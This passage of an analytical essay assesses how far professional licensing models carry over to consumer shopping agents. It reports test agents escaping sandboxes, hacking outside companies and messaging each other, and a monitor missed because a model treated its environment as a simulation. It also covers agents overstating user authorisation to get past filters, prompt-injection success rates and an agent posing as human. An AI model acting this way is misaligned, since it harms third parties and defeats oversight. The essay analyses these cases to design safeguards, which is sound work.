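| Share of errors the user notices | Upper bound after 250 apparently clean cases | Apparently clean cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 6% | 15,000 |
| 5% | 24% | 60,000 |

The last row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests. Shoppers may catch more mistakes when they unpack their groceries, but they may never notice that an order cost £3 more than it should have.

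Complaints are an even weaker basis for an error rate, because users have to notice a problem and then bother to report it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on medicines advises against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. It recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in studies instead, even though this can overstate how common some unseen side effects are. A company that tells users its agent has had "only 40 complaints in a million purchases" would be making the mistake that the guidance is meant to prevent.

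Checking a random sample of the agent's actions thoroughly is better than glancing at all of them. If a user's skimming catches only 5% of errors and she finds none in 3,000 orders, she can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 2%. If she instead compares every line of 250 randomly chosen orders with the receipts and finds no errors, she can set a lower limit on the failure rate than 2%, as long as this check catches more than 60% of errors.

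## What carries over from professionals to software

A careful check of 250 past orders measures only the agent that placed them. The maker can replace the model overnight and keep the name, so a different agent may place next week's orders. Hospitals don't have this problem because a doctor is still the same person after she passes her assessment.

The arrangements for doctors, brokers, contracting officers and new drivers share six parts: a defined scope, evidence of competence, limits on stakes, supervision that gradually decreases, personal accountability and revocation. Software can copy some of these exactly, and occasionally does better than people. Others depend on having a career to lose, or on being the same individual from one month to the next.

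### Scope

Scope carries over fully, and code can enforce it more strictly than a letter of appointment can. A contracting officer with a $1 million warrant can still sign a $2 million contract, and someone then has to sort out the consequences. If an agent's wallet blocks payments over £40, the agent can't make one.

An instruction to the model is weaker, like the café owner's private limit on her manager. It may also leave out things that a person would take for granted. A student doctor taking a patient's history knows without being told not to search her handbag. In 2026, several AI agents did something similar to searching it.

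### Agents that attacked outside companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents had no internet access, but they could use an internal server that downloaded software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited that server to reach the internet and leave each other messages, then went looking for the test answers on other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but had read online that the grading also checked their method. OpenAI's version of the grading didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

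Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents. An outside company had mistakenly left its test systems connected to the internet, but Claude's instructions said there was no connection. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Another uploaded malicious code to the public library that most Python programmers install software from.

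The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

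These incidents don't suggest that Muse is likely to start hacking businesses. The agents had been instructed to attack something, and the testers had removed or reduced the filters that block hacking in public products. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, and Anthropic thinks it unlikely in ordinary use. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also points out that the models at both companies seem to have been trying to finish their assigned tests, with no aims of their own.

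The agents' persistence is more relevant to consumers. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. A shopper can set an impossible task without knowing it, for example by asking for two tickets to a sold-out concert at face value. A very persistent agent might then buy from a tout or borrow a friend's account. The maker should at least make it clear to the agent that it's fine to come back without what the user asked for.

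A milder problem has already appeared in everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a newer model, describes rare cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some even rarer cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. At just under that rate, a service handling ten million actions a day would still have almost 1,000 such cases daily.

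### Evidence of competence

Evidence from a track record carries over only partly, because the model that earned the record may have been replaced. Doctors change too, but slowly and mostly for the better, whereas a new model can suddenly make an agent better in one respect and worse in another. Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous Claude models to ignore explicit constraints or to report finishing a task that it hasn't finished. However, it is less honest under pressure than other recent models, and it accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A family that switched from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.1 might get an agent that is better at respecting a price limit but more likely to believe an unverified message saying the family has agreed to pay more.

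If each new version started from zero, most households would never build up a useful record. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about three months later. In that time, a household that makes 200 purchases a year would make only about 50.

Keeping the whole record would be too generous, but makers, unlike hospitals, can store past cases and run the new version on them before releasing it. The new version gets the same request, messages and prices, but its payments and replies are not sent. Someone then has to read only the cases in which the two versions acted differently. If 3,000 stored purchases produce no new mistakes, the rule of three puts the rate of new mistakes on similar purchases below about 1 in 1,000. Weber and Taneja's design includes a check of this kind, which rejects an update before it takes effect if the quality scores fall. Their system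 can also trace each update to a person's correction or decision, which makes a bad update easier to find and reverse.

Replay is less reliable for negotiations. If the new version opens with a different offer, the log doesn't contain the seller's answer to it, so the maker has to invent one.

Replay can also help to separate judgement from luck, because researchers can put a model through the same situation many times with one fact changed, which a hospital cannot do with a trainee. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped as soon as it identified them as real. A supervisor would probably give a trainee some credit for stopping. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the log, it usually continued the attack. A similar exercise gave a more favourable result for Opus 4.7. It had attacked a company that it had identified as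 real, but it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

An agent's logs are far more complete than a supervisor's memory, but someone has to search them well. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the earliest of the four incidents, from January. It later scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. It found nothing else as serious. Without the logs, some victims might never have known about the break-ins, since the first two companies Anthropic reached had not noticed them.

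Makers can also test an agent on more cases than a trainee would meet in a career, but the tests have to include the right situations. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour this serious because they never included a hacking exercise that looked partly real and had no permitted solution. When the company built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

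### Limits on stakes and the Knight Capital loss

A spending cap constrains software at least as well as a warrant constrains an official. But the maker also needs a combined limit on what all its agents do, because many copies of one system can share a flaw.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of placing a wrong order on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 agents go wrong each day, and all 1,000 will practically never go wrong on the same day. If they share a flaw that something triggers on one day in 100, the average is still 10 a day, but all 1,000 go wrong at once. In Anthropic's tests, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which is a small example of this kind of correlated failure.

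Financial firms learned how expensive a repeated software error can be on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million. The firm used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it failed:

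1. Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. Orders for the programme carried a marker that had once switched on an old feature, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.
2. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the eighth, which still had the old feature.
3. On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the marker. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the marker switched on the old feature.
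4. That feature had once stopped sending small orders when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 and had not retested the feature, so now it didn't stop.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute.

The firm had several safeguards, but they depended on someone noticing. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff generally didn't read emails of that type. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff watched the total grow on a screen that didn't show the limit. Knight had also installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the exchange's programme didn't start until 1 August, so the early stages presumably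 couldn't reveal the fault. Granting an agent authority in stages can likewise fail to reveal faults if nothing difficult happens during those stages.

The SEC already had a rule for this, Rule 15c3-5, which since 2011 has required brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit and capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that are plainly errors, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

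A similar rule would suit shopping agents. If a million households each cap their agent at £40 a week, one bad update could waste £40 million in a week even though no household loses more than £40. The maker could have its software halt all purchases of a certain kind when orders per hour reach, say, five times their normal level. A person would then decide when to restart. The halt should be automatic, because Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half of warnings and didn't act on them. The maker would have to track the number of actions as well as the money spent, since a million cancelled medical appointments might not cost anyone any money that day.

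### Prompt injection

Fraudsters trick brokers and bank clerks too, but AI agents, unlike people, are vulnerable to prompt injection because they take in the user's request and any web page, email or message they read as one stream of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

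David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a box meant for something like a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by marking whatever arrives in the box as data, which the database then never runs as a command. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way.

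OpenAI takes much the same view. In December 2025, the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Six months later, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026).

Models have become better at resisting these attacks, and Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of such attacks. But a model's resistance can depend heavily on where it is working. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agent that shops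 by clicking through websites is closer to the graphical test.

Attackers can probably make 200 attempts on an agent undetected. A con artist who rings the same bank clerk 200 times will get caught, but he can install a popular agent on his own phone and practise on it in private. Text that works on his copy may work on everybody else's.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. Customers will sometimes fool the worker, so the employer's systems limit how much he can refund to any one customer. OpenAI likewise wants to limit the damage when an attack on an agent succeeds. The company expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist manipulation better than a person, but accepts that using one won't always be practical or affordable.

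David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that while an agent is processing text from someone, it should have no more power than that person. An agent reading a message from a Marketplace buyer could then describe the keyboard, but it couldn't look up the seller's address, whatever the buyer wrote.

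A long clean record is no reason to relax such a rule, because few of the people the agent dealt with were trying to trick it.

### Supervision that thins out

Hospitals reduce supervision partly because senior doctors' time is scarce. Software can check other software cheaply, so an agent's maker could keep checking every action indefinitely, much as a brokerage must approve every discretionary order.

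But the agent may mislead the checker. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught its three main incidents. One monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. The check used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. The company's newest monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

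Lighter supervision also relies on the trainee to ask for help. In the middle of ten Cate's scale, she works alone and the supervisor comes when needed, which is safe only if she can tell when she needs help. OpenAI's agents were bad at asking for help. One noted in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", yet the agents went on to a larger break-in over the following days. Supervision therefore carries over to software only partly. Before a maker lets an agent decide when to ask, it should give the agent many unclear requests and count how often it stops to check.

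### Answerability

An agent has no licence or livelihood to lose, so personal answerability doesn't carry over. OpenAI quarantined the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. That keeps the model from doing more harm, but it doesn't give other models a reason to be careful, the way a colleague's dismissal might for a professional.

The company behind the agent can be held accountable instead, but so far this accountability has been rather weak. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and none of the companies whose agents broke out had faced any punishment when TechRadar published *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable told TechRadar that calling such agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". He has a point, and the SEC held Knight responsible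 for what its eighth server did.

Knight's regulator also required a named person to vouch for the controls. A similar rule could make an executive at Meta sign a statement each year that Muse's permission checks, spending limits and emergency stop all work. This would put the executive's career at risk, which would affect how Meta designs the product but would not restrain the agent when it is about to send a message. The rule would also do more to make the agent competent than to make it loyal, because its loyalty depends on how Meta makes money.

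Software has one advantage over professionals, because its maker can correct a fault in every copy. When a doctor learns from a mistake, her colleagues may not hear about it.

### Revocation

A maker can suspend every copy of an agent almost at once, which no licensing office can do with drivers. AISI stopped all its test runs within an hour of its first alert. But someone has to set up a way to stop the agents beforehand. Knight had no procedure for halting its order software when it malfunctioned, so the firm stayed connected to the market while its engineers looked for the fault.

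Closing one route may not be enough either. In early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the server, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. An ordinary user could have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Muse read one employee's Signal messages through her phone's notifications, so disconnecting an app may not stop an agent from seeing the app's contents.

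Revoking permission also can't take back what the agent has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri told the AP that this can include a credit card's whole transaction history. Users can turn off memory sharing between OpenAI's dots and ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received, according to the AP's story in the Los Angeles Times. Users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, though their rights vary by country, and Muse users can delete their message history and some other data.

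A dismissed accountant can't forget her client's finances on request, but software could in principle delete its records of them. In practice, the client has to trust the company to delete everything, and Bagheri warns that it can be unclear how developers store old data. The client's friends and family are in an even weaker position because, as Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech points out, an agent that reads the client's inbox also reads the messages they sent.

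An agent's access to private information should widen in stages, just as its permission to act does, starting with only what the first task needs. Most plans for graduated autonomy omit this because they treat reading as the safe first stage. In the invented example of Helen's grocery agent, the agent spends its first month reading her old orders and receipts. That is harmless enough, but if an agent has read her medical letters, demoting it later for buying badly won't undo that.

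| Part | Does it carry over? | Where software does better | What the maker has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fully | Code can make a forbidden payment impossible | Limits outside the model, including on what it can do while reading a stranger's text |
| Evidence of competence | Partly | Complete logs, replay and very large tests | A fresh check after every update, and tests with hostile messages |
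| Limits on stakes | Fully | A wallet or bank can enforce them automatically | A limit on all copies together |
| Supervision that thins out | Partly | Software can check every act cheaply | Proof that the agent asks when it is unsure |
| Personal answerability | Not at all | A correction can reach every copy | A company and a named executive who answer for the agent |
| Revocation | Partly | Instant suspension of every copy | A tested emergency stop, deletion on request and narrow access to private data |

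## Whose interests the agent serves when it buys and bargains

Even if an executive certified every year that Muse's spending limits worked, a shopper wouldn't know why Muse had picked one shop over another. A human agent's duty of loyalty forbids secret commissions from sellers, but the company that makes a personal AI agent may earn money from the shops the agent buys from.

The software can't owe anyone loyalty. The 2006 edition of the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, called a shopping agent "a tool, not a person" for the purposes of an American anti-hacking law. So any duty of loyalty would have to fall on the maker. Meta might owe it to Muse's users if a court found that Meta had agreed to act for them and under their control, but Meta could reply that it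 only supplies a tool. If courts accept that reply, nobody owes the shopper loyalty. Consumer law would still stop Meta from lying to her about how Muse picks products, but Meta could favour its partners without lying.

### How the makers earn money

When OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that shops would pay a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee wouldn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. In 2026 OpenAI moved away from that checkout and let retailers set up their own apps instead, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep advertising out of Claude.

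Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In September 2026 it made a deal with Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, that lets its agent Muse pay through Shopify's checkout. TecnoAndroid's *Amazon blocca Muse, l'agente IA di Meta* reports that Muse can now find products in Shopify's catalogue if the seller ships to the United States. If Meta takes a share of those sales, it earns more when Muse picks a Shopify seller over a shop outside the deal.

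If every shop pays the agent's maker the same 2% fee on sales, the maker gains nothing by favouring one shop over another at the same price. But the maker still earns $3 on a $150 suitcase and only $2 on a $100 one, and it earns nothing if the agent advises waiting for the January sales.

Some agents openly work for the seller. Bartholomew and Becher, two law professors, note that the software company Salesforce promotes agents that can "effortlessly upsell". Mastercard reports that its shopping assistant has a conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy) 15% to 20% higher than ordinary search. Most people expect a shop assistant to try to sell them things, but they are less likely to expect it from an app that reads their calendar and that its maker calls a personal agent.

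### Taking the first offer

An agent can also get its user a poor deal when nobody is paying its maker. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search for restaurants, message them, receive proposals and pay for one.

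The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what she wanted. If flautas cost $11 on average, an agent that buys them for $10 at the right sort of restaurant scores 22 − 10 = 12, while one that pays $10 at a restaurant without live music scores 0 − 10 = −10.

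When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for customers. The agents did worse with an ordinary keyword search, and worse again with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they saw.

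Every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A related test of search rankings used three identical businesses, and if this one did too, the customers lost nothing by taking the first offer. But an agent that pays before the second offer arrives can't know whether the offers are identical. In a market full of such agents, a business would gain more by replying quickly than by cutting its prices.

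Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by putting fake Michelin listings, invented reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injections in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though a strong injection sometimes worked on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically everything but still shopped poorly in some conditions, taking the first offer every time.

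### Labels and positions on the page

Online shops decide where each product appears and which ones carry badges. To measure how much these choices sway agents, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, assigning badges at random and slightly changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

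They then fitted a standard model of choice:

chance of choosing product j = e^(U_j) / (e^(U_1) + … + e^(U_8))

The score U_j adds up the effects of product j's position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The table shows the model's predictions for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
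|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, a seller with the "Overall Pick" label could charge 92% more and sell as often as without it. The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label adds 1.060 to a product's score, and a higher price subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the price rises. The two effects cancel out when that factor is e^(1.060/1.623), or about 1.92.

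The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. In a real shop they might carry some, and people follow them too, so an agent can reasonably give them weight. But the shop awards the labels, so it could put them on whichever products earn it the most, and many agents would choose those products.

Position mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label. The standard prompt asked only for a "good" product, so a user who says exactly what she wants is probably better protected.

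Sellers can exploit these habits without paying anybody. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The rewrite made little difference in three quarters of cases, but it raised one phone case's share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 percentage points. A seller can't rely on such a gain for long, because updates can change a model's preferences. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top.

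### Bargaining against a stronger agent

When two agents haggle, one may be better at it than the other. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen bargain with each other over 50 real products, including phones, cars and houses. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree, and the experiment used five different budgets.

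Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets: GPT-4o-mini in 0.4% of cases, GPT-4.1 in 2.2%, o3 in 2.7% and Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so the people with the least to spend were most at risk. A bank-enforced spending limit would have stopped these payments.

A bank can't stop an agent from overpaying within the budget. When the budget was 20% above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail, often after telling the seller how much they had. Buyers' agents also haggled less when they had more to spend, and the average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Users would be better off setting the real limit at the bank and giving the agent a lower target.

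Zhu and colleagues then matched weak models against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers earned 7% to 14% less, than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bargained with a copy of itself. The comparison rests on only 39 deals, and houses dominate the totals, so it provides little evidence of what a weak agent would cost someone buying a phone.

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each got $100 for the company's *Project Deal* (2026) and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded real belongings for a week without consulting them. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that left a man with the same snowboard he already owned.

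Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Those differences are roughly 12% to 13% of the average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher initial asking prices.

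The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Participants could compare the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary shoppers can't do. But they were colleagues trading small things with free money, and they might have paid closer attention to a larger purchase, such as a car.

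These four experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. Visa's benchmark is much more recent, but it measures whether a model finds out what a customer needs, so it can't show whether newer models still accept the first offer or favor products with badges. The gap between strong and weak agents is likely to last longer than any particular bias, because companies will keep selling cheap models alongside expensive ones.

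### Why approval doesn't catch a worse deal

Suppose an agent shows its user a black cabin-size suitcase for $140. The colour, size and price all fit her request, so she approves it. Another shop had the same suitcase for $115, but it replied 20 seconds later, after the agent had stopped looking. She could not have discovered this by reading the approval request more carefully.

This weakens all three ways of deciding how much an agent may do alone. Per-action approval fails because the user has almost no chance of catching the error. Under graduated autonomy, the purchase would count as a success, and enough of these would earn the agent more autonomy. Refunds don't help either, because a user who is happy with the suitcase won't return it.

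Each loss is small, but they add up. A household that makes 200 purchases a year at $40 each spends $8,000, so an agent that pays 5% too much costs it $400. The time the agent saves may be worth that much, but the household has no way to find out how much it is overpaying.

The agent could show the runner-up next to its choice, which would help if it had searched properly. But the agent also picks the runner-up, and an expensive one can make a poor choice look like a bargain. A better fix for the agent's habit of accepting the first offer would be a simple rule outside the model that holds the payment until three sellers have replied or an hour has passed.

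### Audits, disclosure and a duty of loyalty

Someone other than the user has to make the comparison. An auditor could take a random sample of an agent's purchases, look for the same items on the same terms on the same day, and record how much less the users could have paid. Allouah and colleagues propose a public dashboard that shows how strongly each shopping agent responds to position, labels, price and ratings. Shoppers could use it to choose an agent, and auditors could check whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour.

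A price comparison can't distinguish a disloyal agent from a clumsy one. The auditor would need a test copy of the agent in which only the payment to its maker changes. If the agent picks a product 12.5% of the time when the seller pays nothing and 20% when the seller pays a commission, the commission is influencing the choice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the auditor would need about 375 test purchases with the commission and 375 without it. The auditor could easily afford this, but the maker would have to cooperate.

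Makers could also disclose what they earn from each purchase. Bartholomew and Becher warn that undisclosed conflicts of interest were already a problem with older recommendation software. They mention that American lawmakers are considering bills to make companies reveal how they trained their models. Such a law wouldn't expose a commission, because a company can favour paying shops in the search results long after training. An approval screen showing that the maker earns $4 from this suitcase and would have earned $1 from the runner-up would be more useful. But many users barely read approval requests, so disclosure would probably help auditors and journalists more than shoppers.

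A legal duty of loyalty would go further. Lawmakers could bar makers from letting payments influence an agent's choices without the user's informed consent, and let users reclaim any hidden commission, as a human agent's clients generally can. The duty would be hard to enforce without audits, and it wouldn't cover the first-offer habit, which is a lack of care, not disloyalty. But it would settle a problem Meta may soon have on Marketplace, where Muse could be bargaining for both buyer and seller. An estate agent who represents both sides of a house sale normally needs both to agree.

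### Shops that refuse agents

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't find the best price at a shop that blocks it. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026 after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complained that Muse browses without identifying itself and seems to collect and keep customers' login details. Meta says it keeps those details in protected storage, where Muse can use them but not read them. TecnoAndroid notes that this answers the complaint about privacy but not the one about access.

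Amazon has a commercial motive as well. The Daily Upside puts Amazon's expected 2026 advertising revenue at nearly $84 billion, much of it from merchants who pay for higher placement in search results. All three models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment were less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", though a better position on the page could more than offset this. Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' websites.

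Other businesses block agents for their own reasons. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that eBay forbids unauthorised purchasing agents, while Walmart, one of Muse's partners, has accidentally blocked Muse with tests meant to keep out bots. Where it can, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents that use a customer's shared password to move money. That seems reasonable, since the bank can't easily tell such an agent from a thief.

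Amazon also sued Perplexity, an AI company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out of its store. Browsers normally send websites a short piece of text that identifies them. If that text had shown when Comet's agent was active, Amazon could have blocked the agent, but Perplexity chose not to reveal this. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent off Amazon, but the appeals court soon put that order on hold.

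On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. When a Comet user asks for something from Amazon, the agent takes screenshots on her computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using the agent as her tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court, and on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues.

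The ruling has limits, and Amazon can still block agents by technical means. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, Amazon can also still sue for breach of its terms of service, and an agent whose maker's servers contact the shop directly might be treated differently. Muse runs on a machine in the cloud, so the decision may protect Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

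Amazon had also argued that the agent might not choose the best product or price, but the court found this a weak reason for a ban. The experiments suggest that the risk is real, though it falls mainly on the shopper, who chose to use the agent.

Agents currently make only about 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, according to a Bain & Company estimate cited in Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, so Amazon loses little by keeping them out. But the agents' users get an incomplete comparison, as Realtid also points out. To be honest with its user, a loyal agent should at least list the shops it couldn't search, saying "the cheapest I found, not counting Amazon or eBay" instead of "the cheapest".

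### People who don't know they are dealing with an agent

Perplexity had a reason not to disclose its agent, since a shop that can recognise an agent can turn it away. The shop could also charge agents higher prices or, if it knows which model an agent uses, tailor its product descriptions to that model's tendencies. As a compromise, an agent could disclose that it is software acting for a customer, but not which model it uses or how much the customer can spend. A shop could still block it, so agents that identify themselves will lose sales to those that don't unless shops agree to admit them or the law requires all agents to identify themselves.

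Private individuals have a stronger claim to know they are dealing with an agent, because they can't run software to detect one and may rely on what it tells them. In Project Deal, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying life had been busy since it moved into its new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human. Everybody in that market knew the traders were AI models, so the story was harmless. A stranger on Marketplace might believe it and wait longer or accept a worse price out of sympathy.

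The law covers part of this. The EU's AI Act requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something online. But California's law defines a bot as an account that software runs entirely or almost entirely, so a seller who writes some of his own messages and leaves the rest to an agent would probably fall outside it.

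A label on each message would work better than a rule about accounts. Meta owns both Muse and Marketplace, so it could mark everything Muse writes there. The man waiting outside Matt Robb's building would then have known that no person had typed "Yep I'm here!" and might have gone home sooner.

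## Utah's trial of staged authority for prescription renewals

Under a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026, an AI system called Doctronic must tell patients they are dealing with software before it discusses renewing their prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in renewal decisions.

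Doctronic does part of a doctor's job and doesn't run errands through the patient's accounts, so it isn't a personal agent in the ordinary sense. But Utah wrote down in advance how the software's authority would grow, which few makers of personal agents have done, and some results are already public.

### A promise not to enforce the law

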